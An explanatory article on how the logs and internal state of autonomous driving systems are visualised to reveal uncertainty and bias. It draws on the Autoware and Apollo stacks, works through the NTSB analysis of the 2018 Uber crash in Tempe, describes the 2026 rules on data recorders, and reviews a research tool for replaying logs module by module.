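# Visualising the Internal State of Autonomous Systems to Show Uncertainty and Bias in Their Decisions

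## What an autonomous system records, and what counts as uncertainty and bias

An autonomous system is a vehicle or robot that chooses its own actions from sensor input. While running, it writes a log, a time-stamped record of sensor readings, intermediate results and commands. The intermediate results are part of its internal state, the information it holds between sensing and acting, such as the label "bicycle" on a cluster of laser returns or the bicycle's predicted path. Because a raw log produces numbers far faster than anyone can read them, visualisation presents them as video overlays, charts, maps and alarms, so that people can see where the system was uncertain and which errors recur.

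### One cyclist in a modular system's log

In a modular system, separate programs handle different parts of the job. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual chain: perception finds and classifies objects, prediction forecasts their movement over several seconds, planning generates a path for the vehicle, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Localisation estimates where the vehicle itself is and supplies that estimate to the other modules. Autoware, an open-source driving stack, is a convenient example because its developers publish the format of the messages its modules exchange. Suppose a car running Autoware is about to turn left across an oncoming lane in which a cyclist is approaching.

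Localisation logs the car's position, velocity and acceleration. Autoware's *Localization* attaches a covariance to each, which is a table of numbers showing how large the errors are likely to be and how they vary together. The design calls for Autoware to publish these estimates at least 50 times a second. The covariance also matters for the cyclist's estimated position, because the software places the cyclist on the map relative to the car.

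The perception component records the cyclist as an object. Autoware gives each object an identifier, a probability that it exists, a label with a confidence, a shape, and a position and speed. An entry might give 0.95 for existence, 0.7 for "bicycle" and 0.2 for "motorcycle" (invented numbers). Autoware's *Planning* also lists two cruder outputs that accompany the objects: a cloud of obstacle points without shape or velocity, and an occupancy grid, a map of cells in which blind spots are marked UNKNOWN.

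Prediction adds estimates of where the cyclist may go next. In Autoware, each object can have up to ten predicted paths, each with a confidence value, so the log might contain "straight on" at 0.8 and "turns off" at 0.2. Autoware's developers put prediction inside the perception module, so a bad forecast can be classed as a perception error even if the system detected the cyclist correctly.

The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path, logs that path as a series of points with a speed and an acceleration at each. It also logs reasons, which Autoware's *Planning factors* defines. The entry for this cyclist would probably be "intersection", defined as obstacles in other lanes in the path. The entry also includes the stopping position, the distance to it, and a status that changes from APPROACHING to STOPPED.

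The control component logs a target steering angle and the rate at which to reach it, plus a target velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Autoware's *Control component design* deliberately leaves out pedal positions, which a separate adapter calculates for each type of vehicle. Anyone who wants to know how hard the brakes were applied also needs the vehicle's status messages.

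The documentation of Apollo (2024), Baidu's open driving platform, describes a recorder that saves the messages each module publishes, for training models and analysing problems. A sample listing from cyber_record, a tool for reading Apollo's files, covers 0.14 seconds and 34 messages: 15 position estimates, 15 chassis reports, two sets of predictions, one planned path and one old route. The stages evidently run at very different rates, so a display that draws the newest position beside the newest plan may combine data from different moments. The file also has no camera or lidar (laser distance scanner) channel, so nobody could use it to check whether a cyclist was really there.

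### What an end-to-end model leaves to log

An end-to-end model is one neural network trained to go from sensor input to a planned path or action. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes the extreme form, which has no separate lane or traffic light detection and represents the whole scene implicitly. In this model's log, the cyclist appears as pixels in the input and as a slower or shifted path in the output. Between the two, the log contains only activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces for one input, if engineers chose to save them. No activation is labelled "cyclist", so researchers have to find out afterwards which ones correspond to cyclists, using tools such as the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features.

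Many current models have more to record than that. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many influential systems keep intermediate outputs such as object lists and occupancy maps, and count as end-to-end because training ties these parts to the final driving behaviour. Others learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks, which makes them easier to interpret, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). Such a model can log a box around the cyclist, but the box and the path are separate outputs, and the network may have computed the path without relying on whatever produced the box. This is less likely with a modular planner, because it works from the published messages.

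Some designs are mixed. According to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, the rule-based planner is still the default, but an operator can launch a learned one in its place. The learned planner takes in the same tracked objects, so the car's log can record a cyclist in readable form even though the basis for the planner's decision lies in its activations.

### Sensed, inferred, decided

A display can show what the sensors picked up, what the system inferred from it, or what the system decided and why. In the cyclist example, these are the laser points, the labelled box with its predicted paths, and the decision to stop, with the reason "intersection". Screens often draw all three in one picture, where a viewer can easily mistake a crisp box for a sensor measurement.

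Empty road is even harder to interpret, because a blank patch may be road that the scanner covered and found clear, a blind spot, or a place where the detector reported nothing. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, note that ordinary object detectors attach a confidence to each box they report but none to the area outside the boxes. Their detector estimates the expected number of object centres in any region of the image, which gives the probability that the region contains none. An expected count of 0.05, for example, gives a probability of about 95%. A display needs an estimate of this kind to show how likely a blank patch is to be empty.

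The reason for an action can also be missing from the display. Autoware's default software produces the reasons shown on screen by translating the name of the planning module that acted, and it skips modules for which it has no translation. It gives no reason when the car slows to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, although the message format has a word for this. A blank field therefore does not mean that nothing ahead caused the slowdown.

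### Uncertainty and calibration

Machine learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. At dusk and at long range, the cyclist may cover only a dozen grey pixels that fit a bicycle and a moped equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data could reduce it. If the cyclist rides a recumbent and the training set had none, the classification may be uncertain even when the image is sharp. Engineers can use this distinction to judge whether collecting more images of recumbents would help.

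The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less clear than it looks. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) reports the view that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric for one model and epistemic for another. A second input, such as radar added to the camera at dusk, can separate two classes that overlapped before, but it can also create combinations of inputs that the training data never covered. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two terms are not enough to describe all the quantities researchers have used them for. They also object to treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. A map labelled "epistemic uncertainty" therefore needs a note on what its makers calculated.

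Even a plain confidence score can mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) describes two explanations for a "person" detection with a low score. The detector may be looking at a picture of a person on a billboard and be rightly unsure. The detection may also be a spare prediction for a real pedestrian, because this family of detectors produces several predictions for one object and training pushes the scores of the spare ones towards zero. In that case, the low score has little to do with doubt about the pedestrian.

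Confidence scores can be trusted if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match the share of cases that turn out right. If a detector reports 100 detections at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had reported the same detections at 70% confidence, it would be well calibrated but would have made just as many mistakes.

The common summary figure is expected calibration error. It sorts detections into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of detections in it. Because of this weighting, a large number of well-calibrated detections at low confidence can hide overconfidence in the rest. If another 900 detections at 5% confidence, of which 45 are right, were added to the 100 above, their gap would be zero and the overall error would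 fall from 20 points to 2, although the detections on which a car would act would be as overconfident as before. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the large number of low-confidence detections as a drawback of the measure, and adds that a missed object has no confidence attached. The calculation therefore leaves out any cyclist the detector failed to report.

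In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. At night, the accuracy of YOLO11m, one of three detectors from the fast YOLO family, fell by 54%, while its calibration error improved slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014. DETR, a transformer-based detector, had a high calibration error by day (0.44) and a higher one at night (0.58). Calibration may or may not degrade in unfamiliar conditions, then, and a low calibration error is not evidence that a detector still finds objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibrating the detector afterwards improved its confidence scores, but fog still reduced its ability to locate objects.

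### Three senses of bias

Systematic bias is an error that recurs for a definable set of conditions, places or people. The word "bias" covers different problems that need different displays.

Some detection errors depend on conditions such as lighting. In the test by Mahin and colleagues, all five detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their accuracy at night and at most 3% in fog. The fog and night images come from the same dataset, so a change of dataset probably does not explain the loss at night. The size of that loss is less certain, because the average gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight and the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. For cars, which had 2,000 examples, the detectors lost 22% to 34% of their accuracy at night. The test had no class for cyclists.

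Other errors affect some groups of people more than others. A detector might miss children more often than adults, or people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, in the same light and at the same distance. The comparison has to hold those conditions fixed, because a group that appears mostly in night images will seem harder to detect for that reason alone. An average error rate over all pedestrians cannot show this bias, however large the test.

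A system may also rely on a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right answer in training without causing it. If most cyclists in the training images ride in painted lanes, a network can do well by responding to the paint. This may cause no errors in testing if the test images share the same coincidence, but the network fails on streets without paint. Counting errors is therefore a poor way to look for shortcuts. Researchers instead use interventions, deliberate changes to an input or an internal feature, such as erasing the paint while keeping the cyclist, to see whether the decision changes.

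### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The same test distinguishes faithful explanations, which identify what produced the decision, from plausible ones, which give a reason that a sensible person would accept. For example, a car might brake and display "slowing for cyclist" when the network had responded to the brake lights of a van ahead. The message is plausible, and harmless on this occasion, but it would leave an engineer confident that the car brakes for cyclists. Removing the cyclist from the recorded images and running the network again would expose the mistake, because the car would still brake.

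The risk varies with the system's design. A rule-based planner's stated reason for stopping comes from the module that ordered the stop, so it is tied to the decision, but it does not explain why the perception system detected a cyclist. Vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output actions, can also generate text meant to explain the chosen path. Fluent text does not show that the stated reason is linked to the path, so that link has to be tested.

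### The displays and the people who use them

Playback lets a viewer pause a recorded drive at the moment when the cyclist's label changed. A timeline plots chosen values against time and can show that the label flickered for a second before the car braked. An image overlay draws boxes, colours or heat maps on the camera picture. To view activations, engineers often use a two-dimensional projection, which reduces the thousands of numbers for each image to two coordinates and plots the image as a dot near others with similar activations. This can make clusters of failures easy to spot, but the compression distorts distances, so a cluster is a reason to inspect the images themselves.

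Linked views are displays connected so that a selection in one filters the others. In an example from *Geo-Context Aware Study of Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Spatial Video Data* (2021), an analyst selects the trips on which all three driving models were right less than half the time, sees where those trips lie on a city map, keeps only the places with wrong predictions, and then opens the street images from those places. This order follows the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's rule, "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand", which Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues quote in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022).

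That way of working suits engineers, who have hours to study thousands of drives and are looking for recurring errors. People who supervise or ride in the vehicle have only seconds to learn whether the car has detected a cyclist and what it will do. Autoware's developers intend the planning reasons for them and for people near the car. Investigators have a single event and a log that nobody can extend, so the exact times and any gaps in the log matter to them.

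All three depend on how much of the uncertainty is shown on the screen. In *The Role of Uncertainty, Awareness, and Trust in Visual Analytics*, Sacha, Senaratne and colleagues (2016) trace how uncertainty accumulates from the data through the model to the visualisation, where low resolution and clutter add more. They cite Skeels and colleagues, who rated unidentified unknowns as the worst kind of missing information because they lead people to trust the system too much. Overstating uncertainty also does harm, because a supervisor who gets a warning for every shadow may soon stop looking at the warnings.

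## The 2018 Tempe crash: reading a car's changing beliefs from its log

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside a crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it.

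Uber's system was modular, so its log contained readable labels and predicted paths for the objects around the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, turned part of that log into a timeline, a table in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), repeats the table with more precise speeds.

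### The last 5.6 seconds

The table below follows the NTSB's entries for the pedestrian. "Other" was the system's label for an unknown object, and "static" means the system predicted the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
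| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
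| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | No new path; the operator takes the wheel |

Radar detected the pedestrian when the car was still more than 100 m away, and the system tracked her until the impact. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and for about four seconds it did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

The speed in the table falls from 44.8 to 43.2 mph before the system recognised any danger because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, which the software had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. On a graph, this would look like a reaction to the pedestrian. The table lists only changes and compresses the busiest 1.1 seconds into one row, so a reader cannot tell how often the label switched or how long each label lasted.

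### A new label erased the object's past

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the object's label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane, while an object labelled "other" had no goal. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already located the object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history.

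The table shows this effect. At 4.2 seconds the label changes to "vehicle", and the predicted path is still static, although lidar first detected the object a second earlier. At 3.9 seconds the label is still "vehicle", and the software has a little history again and predicts travel along the left lane. The same thing happens with "bicycle" at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds. Changing the label did not make the earlier lidar positions less accurate, because where an object has been does not depend on what it is. The radar's estimate of her speed did not help either, because when lidar first detected her at 5.2 seconds, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine.

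When a system changes an object's label from "vehicle" to "other" and back several times in about a second, it cannot identify the object. A planner could have slowed the car in response. Instead, after each change, Uber's software made a definite prediction that the object was standing still, outside the car's path. An engineer who plotted the logged labels against time would have spotted the uncertainty immediately, but nothing in the car used it.

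It is harder to tell what kind of uncertainty this was. The NTSB's table gives no confidence scores, so the competing labels may have had nearly equal scores, or the system may have switched confidently from one to another. The uncertainty could have been aleatoric, for example if the laser returns fitted several kinds of object, or epistemic, if the training data contained few people pushing bicycles across a road.

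The discarded history does not explain everything, either. The table shows no change between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, so the label stayed at "bicycle" for that second and the software had a history to use. At walking pace, the pedestrian must have moved more than a metre towards the car's lane in that time, but the software still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed the movement the sensors measured.

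At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed to "other" again as the object began to overlap the car's lane. The software assumed the object was static and planned to steer around it on the right, but the pedestrian was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. By the time the label changed again 0.3 seconds later, that plan was no longer possible.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous locations when its label changes, then ran the sensor data recorded in the crash through a September 2018 version. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version labelled the pedestrian correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version included other changes too, so the test does not show how much keeping the previous locations helped.

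### No goal for people away from a crosswalk

Even if Uber's software had labelled the pedestrian correctly, it would not have assigned them an explicit goal, because they were not near a crosswalk. It could still have used their observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it had continuously detected them as a pedestrian.

Each rule made the other's effect worse. If the label of someone at a crosswalk changed briefly and then returned to "pedestrian", the software still had a goal from which to predict a crossing. For someone crossing elsewhere, it needed an unbroken run of "pedestrian" labels. This is a systematic bias against people who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB says the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It also says the system never labelled her a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. But the rule it describes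 affects goals rather than labels, and the NTSB does not explain how the location could have changed the label.

The evidence for this bias is the rule itself, which investigators learned from Uber. The log of one crash could not have established it, because a single error may be a fluke. Collision counts would not have revealed it either. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none had hit a pedestrian in the 37 earlier crashes and incidents the company recorded across its test fleet. A more direct check would have been to collect recordings of people crossing the road and compare how well the software predicted their paths at crosswalks and elsewhere.

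Pedestrians were not especially rare there. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that stretch of road in 24 hours in June 2018, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. The NTSB faulted Uber for not adequately managing risks the company had anticipated, including the system's inability to classify a pedestrian crossing midblock and predict their path.

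### How late the car could have stopped

Under constant braking, a car's stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s². At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the stopping distance at that limit is 20.1² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 m.

That figure assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³, so the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². During that time it would travel about 26 m and lose only 4.9 m/s. Stopping from the remaining 15.2 m/s would take another 16.5 m, for a total of about 42 m.

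A feature that Uber called action suppression caused a further delay. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. At 20.1 m/s, one second adds 20 m and raises the total to about 62 m.

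| What the calculation includes | Distance needed to stop | Latest start, in seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 29 m | 1.4 |
| Braking that builds up gradually | 42 m | 2.1 |
| Gradual braking after one second of suppression | 62 m | 3.1 |

The last row is a worst case. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. If the software had predicted the collision from more than about 42 m away, the car could have stopped within those limits, and the software would have had no reason to suppress braking. It therefore had to predict the collision by about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the label was "bicycle" and the predicted path was the left lane. The software detected the danger 0.9 seconds too late, when the car was about 22 m away, and then suppressed braking for one of the remaining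 1.2 seconds.

When the suppression ended, the design still did not call for hard braking, because maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision. In that case, the software was to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and a communication delay makes it unclear whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

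The brakes could have slowed the car much more. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². From 43.2 mph, it would have needed about 21 m to stop, nearly all of the distance left when the software recognised the emergency. Because brakes take a moment to respond, the car would probably still have reached the point of impact. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, its speed there would have been about 15 mph instead of 39. The pedestrian would also have had more time to walk clear.

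The XC90 had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo's specification for pedestrian detection covered speeds only up to 43 mph.

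After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active while its own system was driving. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal cell phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The log describes the software in such detail that a reader could easily conclude that the labels caused the crash instead.

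Much of the evidence for this came from other records. A camera facing into the car showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the pedestrian, and looked up about 1 second before impact, so almost all of the label changes happened while her eyes were off the road. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to interact with the system, but the tablet's data showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

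The system's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement. Uber's design relied on the operator to act during the one second of action suppression, but no alert sounded when it began. Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

In the car's video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, as if the person had appeared from the dark. Investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the recording. The video alone would have supported a different account of the crash from the lidar and radar data, which show an object clearly in range for more than five seconds.

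The NTSB also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The agency traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture.
- The pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained methamphetamine.
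- Insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transportation department.

Few of these factors would show up in a log of labels and paths. For example, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed the footage showing how operators behaved.

### Records supplied by the company under investigation

Investigators needed Uber's help to extract the labels and predicted paths. Uber gave them a summary of the relevant data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle information, which they used to build the timeline. The group behind the *Vehicle Automation Report* included Uber's chief of staff for automated driving and a Volvo director. The NTSB had little alternative to relying on Uber, since only Uber had the software and knowledge needed to interpret its log.

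Investigators could check only part of Uber's data against an independent source. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded data such as speed, and the NTSB found these consistent with Uber's. The labels and paths, which explain the car's behaviour, had no second source, so nobody outside Uber could verify them. Volvo's collision avoidance system might have provided another account of what was in the road, but it was switched off and recorded nothing. There is no sign that Uber altered the data, and the timeline is unflattering to the company.

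### What automated vehicles must record in 2026

The labels from Tempe exist because Uber chose to log them; an ordinary event data recorder would not have saved them. The European Union rules for these recorders define terms such as anti-lock brake activity, airbag warning lamp status and the change in velocity during a crash. Investigators could have used data like these to reconstruct how the car moved and braked, but not how it interpreted the object ahead.

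On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that vehicles will have to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight.

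These rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft regulation on July 30 and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping already requires a DSSAD.

The new recorder logs time-stamped events such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safe state, according to a summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. When an event such as a collision triggers a fuller recording, the recorder must also save continuous data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors. The UN working group on recorders agreed to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That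 window would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, although the camera there showed the pedestrian for only the last 2 seconds.

It is less clear whether the recorder would save a label. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that the working group approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026, so the recorder would probably save some record of what the system detected. But the published summaries of the group's papers don't mention predicted paths or a history of label changes. If the final data list also omits them, investigators might not be able to learn from a compliant recorder that the software had expected the pedestrian to stand still.

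This may follow from the recorder's purpose. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group told its parent body the main aim was to monitor safety performance and establish when the automated system was in control, and that questions of liability were secondary. Some end-to-end models also produce no object labels or predicted paths for other road users, so a recorder would have none to save.

The rules should at least make the data easier to access. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard. Investigators would then need less help from the manufacturer to retrieve the data, but they might still need just as much help to understand it.

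At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the country was writing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The United States takes part in a parallel UN agreement, under which each country decides how to bring a global regulation into its own law. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Separately, companies already have to report certain incidents involving automated vehicles, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew that requirement in a streamlined form. Having to report a crash does not in itself require a company to save the labels and paths that preceded it.

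US companies have voluntary guidance from SAE International on what to save. *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2020) recommends recording 39 data elements, 14 of them new and specific to driverless vehicles. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) specifies a minimum set of data and a common format, on the grounds that the driving system may be the only source of information about a collision.

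Carmakers are wary of making such records compulsory. In its comments to the regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, supported the UN rules but warned that the recorder's data, together with the required safety documents and incident reports, would create extensive evidence for lawsuits. It asked for legal protection for companies' internal safety analyses and raised concerns about privacy and access to the data.

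## Replaying a driving system's log module by module

The NTSB built its Tempe timeline from one log, with Uber's help. *Interpreting Autonomous Driving Corner Cases* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets engineers do similar work on any recorded drive of a modular system. Seven of the eight researchers are at Fudan University and one is at the electric carmaker NIO. They study corner cases, rare situations in which driving software behaves unexpectedly, and test the tool on Baidu's Apollo.

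### Ten modules reduced to five

Apollo's modules exchange messages over named channels, and even one channel carries a large amount of data. The researchers therefore took their data from Dreamview, Apollo's own web display, which already collects information from the other modules and sends it to a browser. This means the tool can show only what Dreamview receives. The researchers captured and saved the messages Dreamview sent to the browser, then sorted them by module.

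Sun and colleagues count ten modules in Apollo and regroup them into the five usual parts of a modular system, from localisation to control. Siren detection goes into perception, route-finding into planning, and the link to the car's chassis into control. They leave out Dreamview and a module that manages complex scenarios. Because planning now includes route-finding, an engineer who traces a fault to planning still has to find out whether it began with the route or the path. The design could work on other modular systems, although they tried it only on Apollo.

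They also left out most of the planner's internal calculations because they thought the mathematics would make the display too hard to read. They kept the path the planner produced and its decisions about each object.

### From a sudden brake to one module

An analyst starts with the metric view, which plots acceleration, braking, heading, steering, throttle and speed against time. It is a horizon chart, which cuts each line graph into bands of equal height and overlays them so that all the graphs fit into a narrow strip. Sudden braking stands out, but the chart hides exact values. A slider moves the other views to the chosen moment.

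The environment view reconstructs the scene in 3D, with lanes, traffic lights and surrounding objects. The pipeline view summarises the five modules at that moment. Its perception panel draws each detected object as a rectangle. The rectangle's colour shows the object's type, and its area shows the object's importance, a score that the tool calculates. The planning panel shows each object's direction and distance, and when the analyst hovers over an object, it also shows the planner's decision about that object.

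Clicking on a module opens its details. For prediction, the tool draws the path an object actually took beside the paths the system predicted for it at each moment, with a density map of all the predicted positions. For localisation and control, it plots exact values and their rates of change.

For planning, the tool uses dynamic time warping to compare each planned path with the one before it. The method pairs the points on the two paths in order, adds the distances between paired points, and keeps the pairing with the smallest total. A high total is supposed to mean that the car has changed its plan. Suppose the old path runs through points 0, 1 and 2 metres ahead. If the new path has the same first two points but its last point is 1 metre to the left, the total is 1. If the new path continues straight through points 1, 2 and 3 metres ahead, the total is 2, although the car has not changed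 course. A peak on this graph can therefore partly reflect how far the car travelled between plans.

In the last view, the analyst saves a finding with its time, module, metric and value, adds a comment, and places it on a timeline.

### How the tool ranks objects

An object's importance score combines six factors: its distance from the car sideways, along the direction of travel and in a straight line, its volume, and its risks of sideways and lengthwise collision given its speed. Objects that are nearer, larger or more likely to collide with the car score higher.

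Two standard ranking methods combine the factors into one importance score. TOPSIS scores a value by how close it is to the best value and how far it is from the worst. For a single factor, this is the gap between the value and the worst value, divided by the gap between the worst and the best. The analytic hierarchy process sets the weights. People compare the factors two at a time and judge how much more one matters than the other, and a calculation converts their answers into weights that add up to 1. The importance score is the weighted sum of the factors' TOPSIS scores.

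Take a parked truck and a pedestrian who is walking towards the car's path (all numbers are invented).

| Factor | Parked truck | Pedestrian | Scores 1 (the other scores 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance | 3 m | 5 m | Truck |
| Distance ahead | 4 m | 12 m | Truck |
| Straight-line distance | 5 m | 13 m | Truck |
| Volume | 60 m³ | 0.5 m³ | Truck |
| Sideways collision risk | 0 | 0.9 | Pedestrian |
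| Lengthwise collision risk | 0.3 | 0.6 | Pedestrian |

With only two objects, the one with the best value on a factor scores 1 and the other scores 0. If the six weights are equal, the truck's importance is 0.67 and the pedestrian's is 0.33. If the two collision risks are weighted 0.3 each and the other four factors 0.1 each, the pedestrian's importance is 0.6 and the truck's is 0.4.

Sun and colleagues publish neither their weights nor their formulas for collision risk, so nobody else can work out which of these rankings their tool would give. Distance also counts three times, since the straight-line distance can be calculated from the other two distances. If the tool takes the best and worst values from the objects in view, as TOPSIS normally does, an object's importance can change merely because another object has appeared.

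### Braking in the middle of an intersection

Both case studies come from one Apollo scene, in which the car turns left at an intersection and then drives straight. The metric view showed three suspicious periods, and the researchers examined two of them. They give times as numbered steps in the log, not seconds.

In the first case, the car brakes sharply while crossing the intersection. At step 28, before the braking, the system's predicted path for an object ahead and to the left ends in an odd straight segment, while the paths for other objects are smooth curves. The prediction details show a probable left turn, but the object kept straight and stopped before the intersection. Braking increases slightly at step 33 and strongly at step 35. The path comparison peaks at step 34, when the new path bends a little to the right, away from the object.

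The researchers blame the prediction module. Experts who later explored the case considered the object's recorded speed of over 7 m/s abnormal so close to an intersection. They said prediction should be more cautious about such objects if the speed was right, but that the fault lay in perception if it was wrong. But 7 m/s is about 25 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car, and the researchers do not say what kind of object it was.

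The order of events fits their account but does not prove it. The brake began to rise one step before the peak in the path comparison, so the change of plan at that peak cannot have started the braking. An earlier, smaller change might have started it, or the tool may have lined up messages from slightly different moments.

### Slowing for a pedestrian on a straight road

In the second case, the car releases the throttle at step 158, steers at 159 and brakes at 160. A pedestrian is coming towards it and another road user is following it. The follower behaves normally throughout, so the researchers focus on the pedestrian. The prediction details show a series of paths with different intentions, and the researchers conclude that the module is unstable when it predicts pedestrians.

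The experts were less critical. They said that pedestrians are hard to predict and that the system needs several steps to determine confidently that one does not intend to cross, so engineers should try to shorten that time. On this reading, the changing predictions partly reflect real uncertainty, and slowing down is a sensible response. Uber's car in Tempe, by contrast, kept its speed while its predictions changed.

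Both cases end with a suspect. Nobody altered the suspected module and ran the scene again to see whether the unexpected braking disappeared.

### What the reviewers said

Sun and colleagues held a 90-minute workshop for experts, with a tutorial, a demonstration of the two cases, questions, free exploration and a questionnaire. They do not say how many people took part, but the average scores are consistent with six reviewers giving whole-number marks, or three if half marks were allowed. Three experts from a Chinese electric vehicle company had advised on the design for about a year, and they may have been among the reviewers.

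The five views together averaged 20.5 out of 25 for accuracy and 19.67 for efficiency. The importance score and the path comparison together averaged 8.33 out of 10 for suitability and 8.67 for efficiency. These scores are opinions from people who had just seen the researchers explain the cases. The workshop did not measure whether engineers found faults faster or more often with these tools than with their usual ones.

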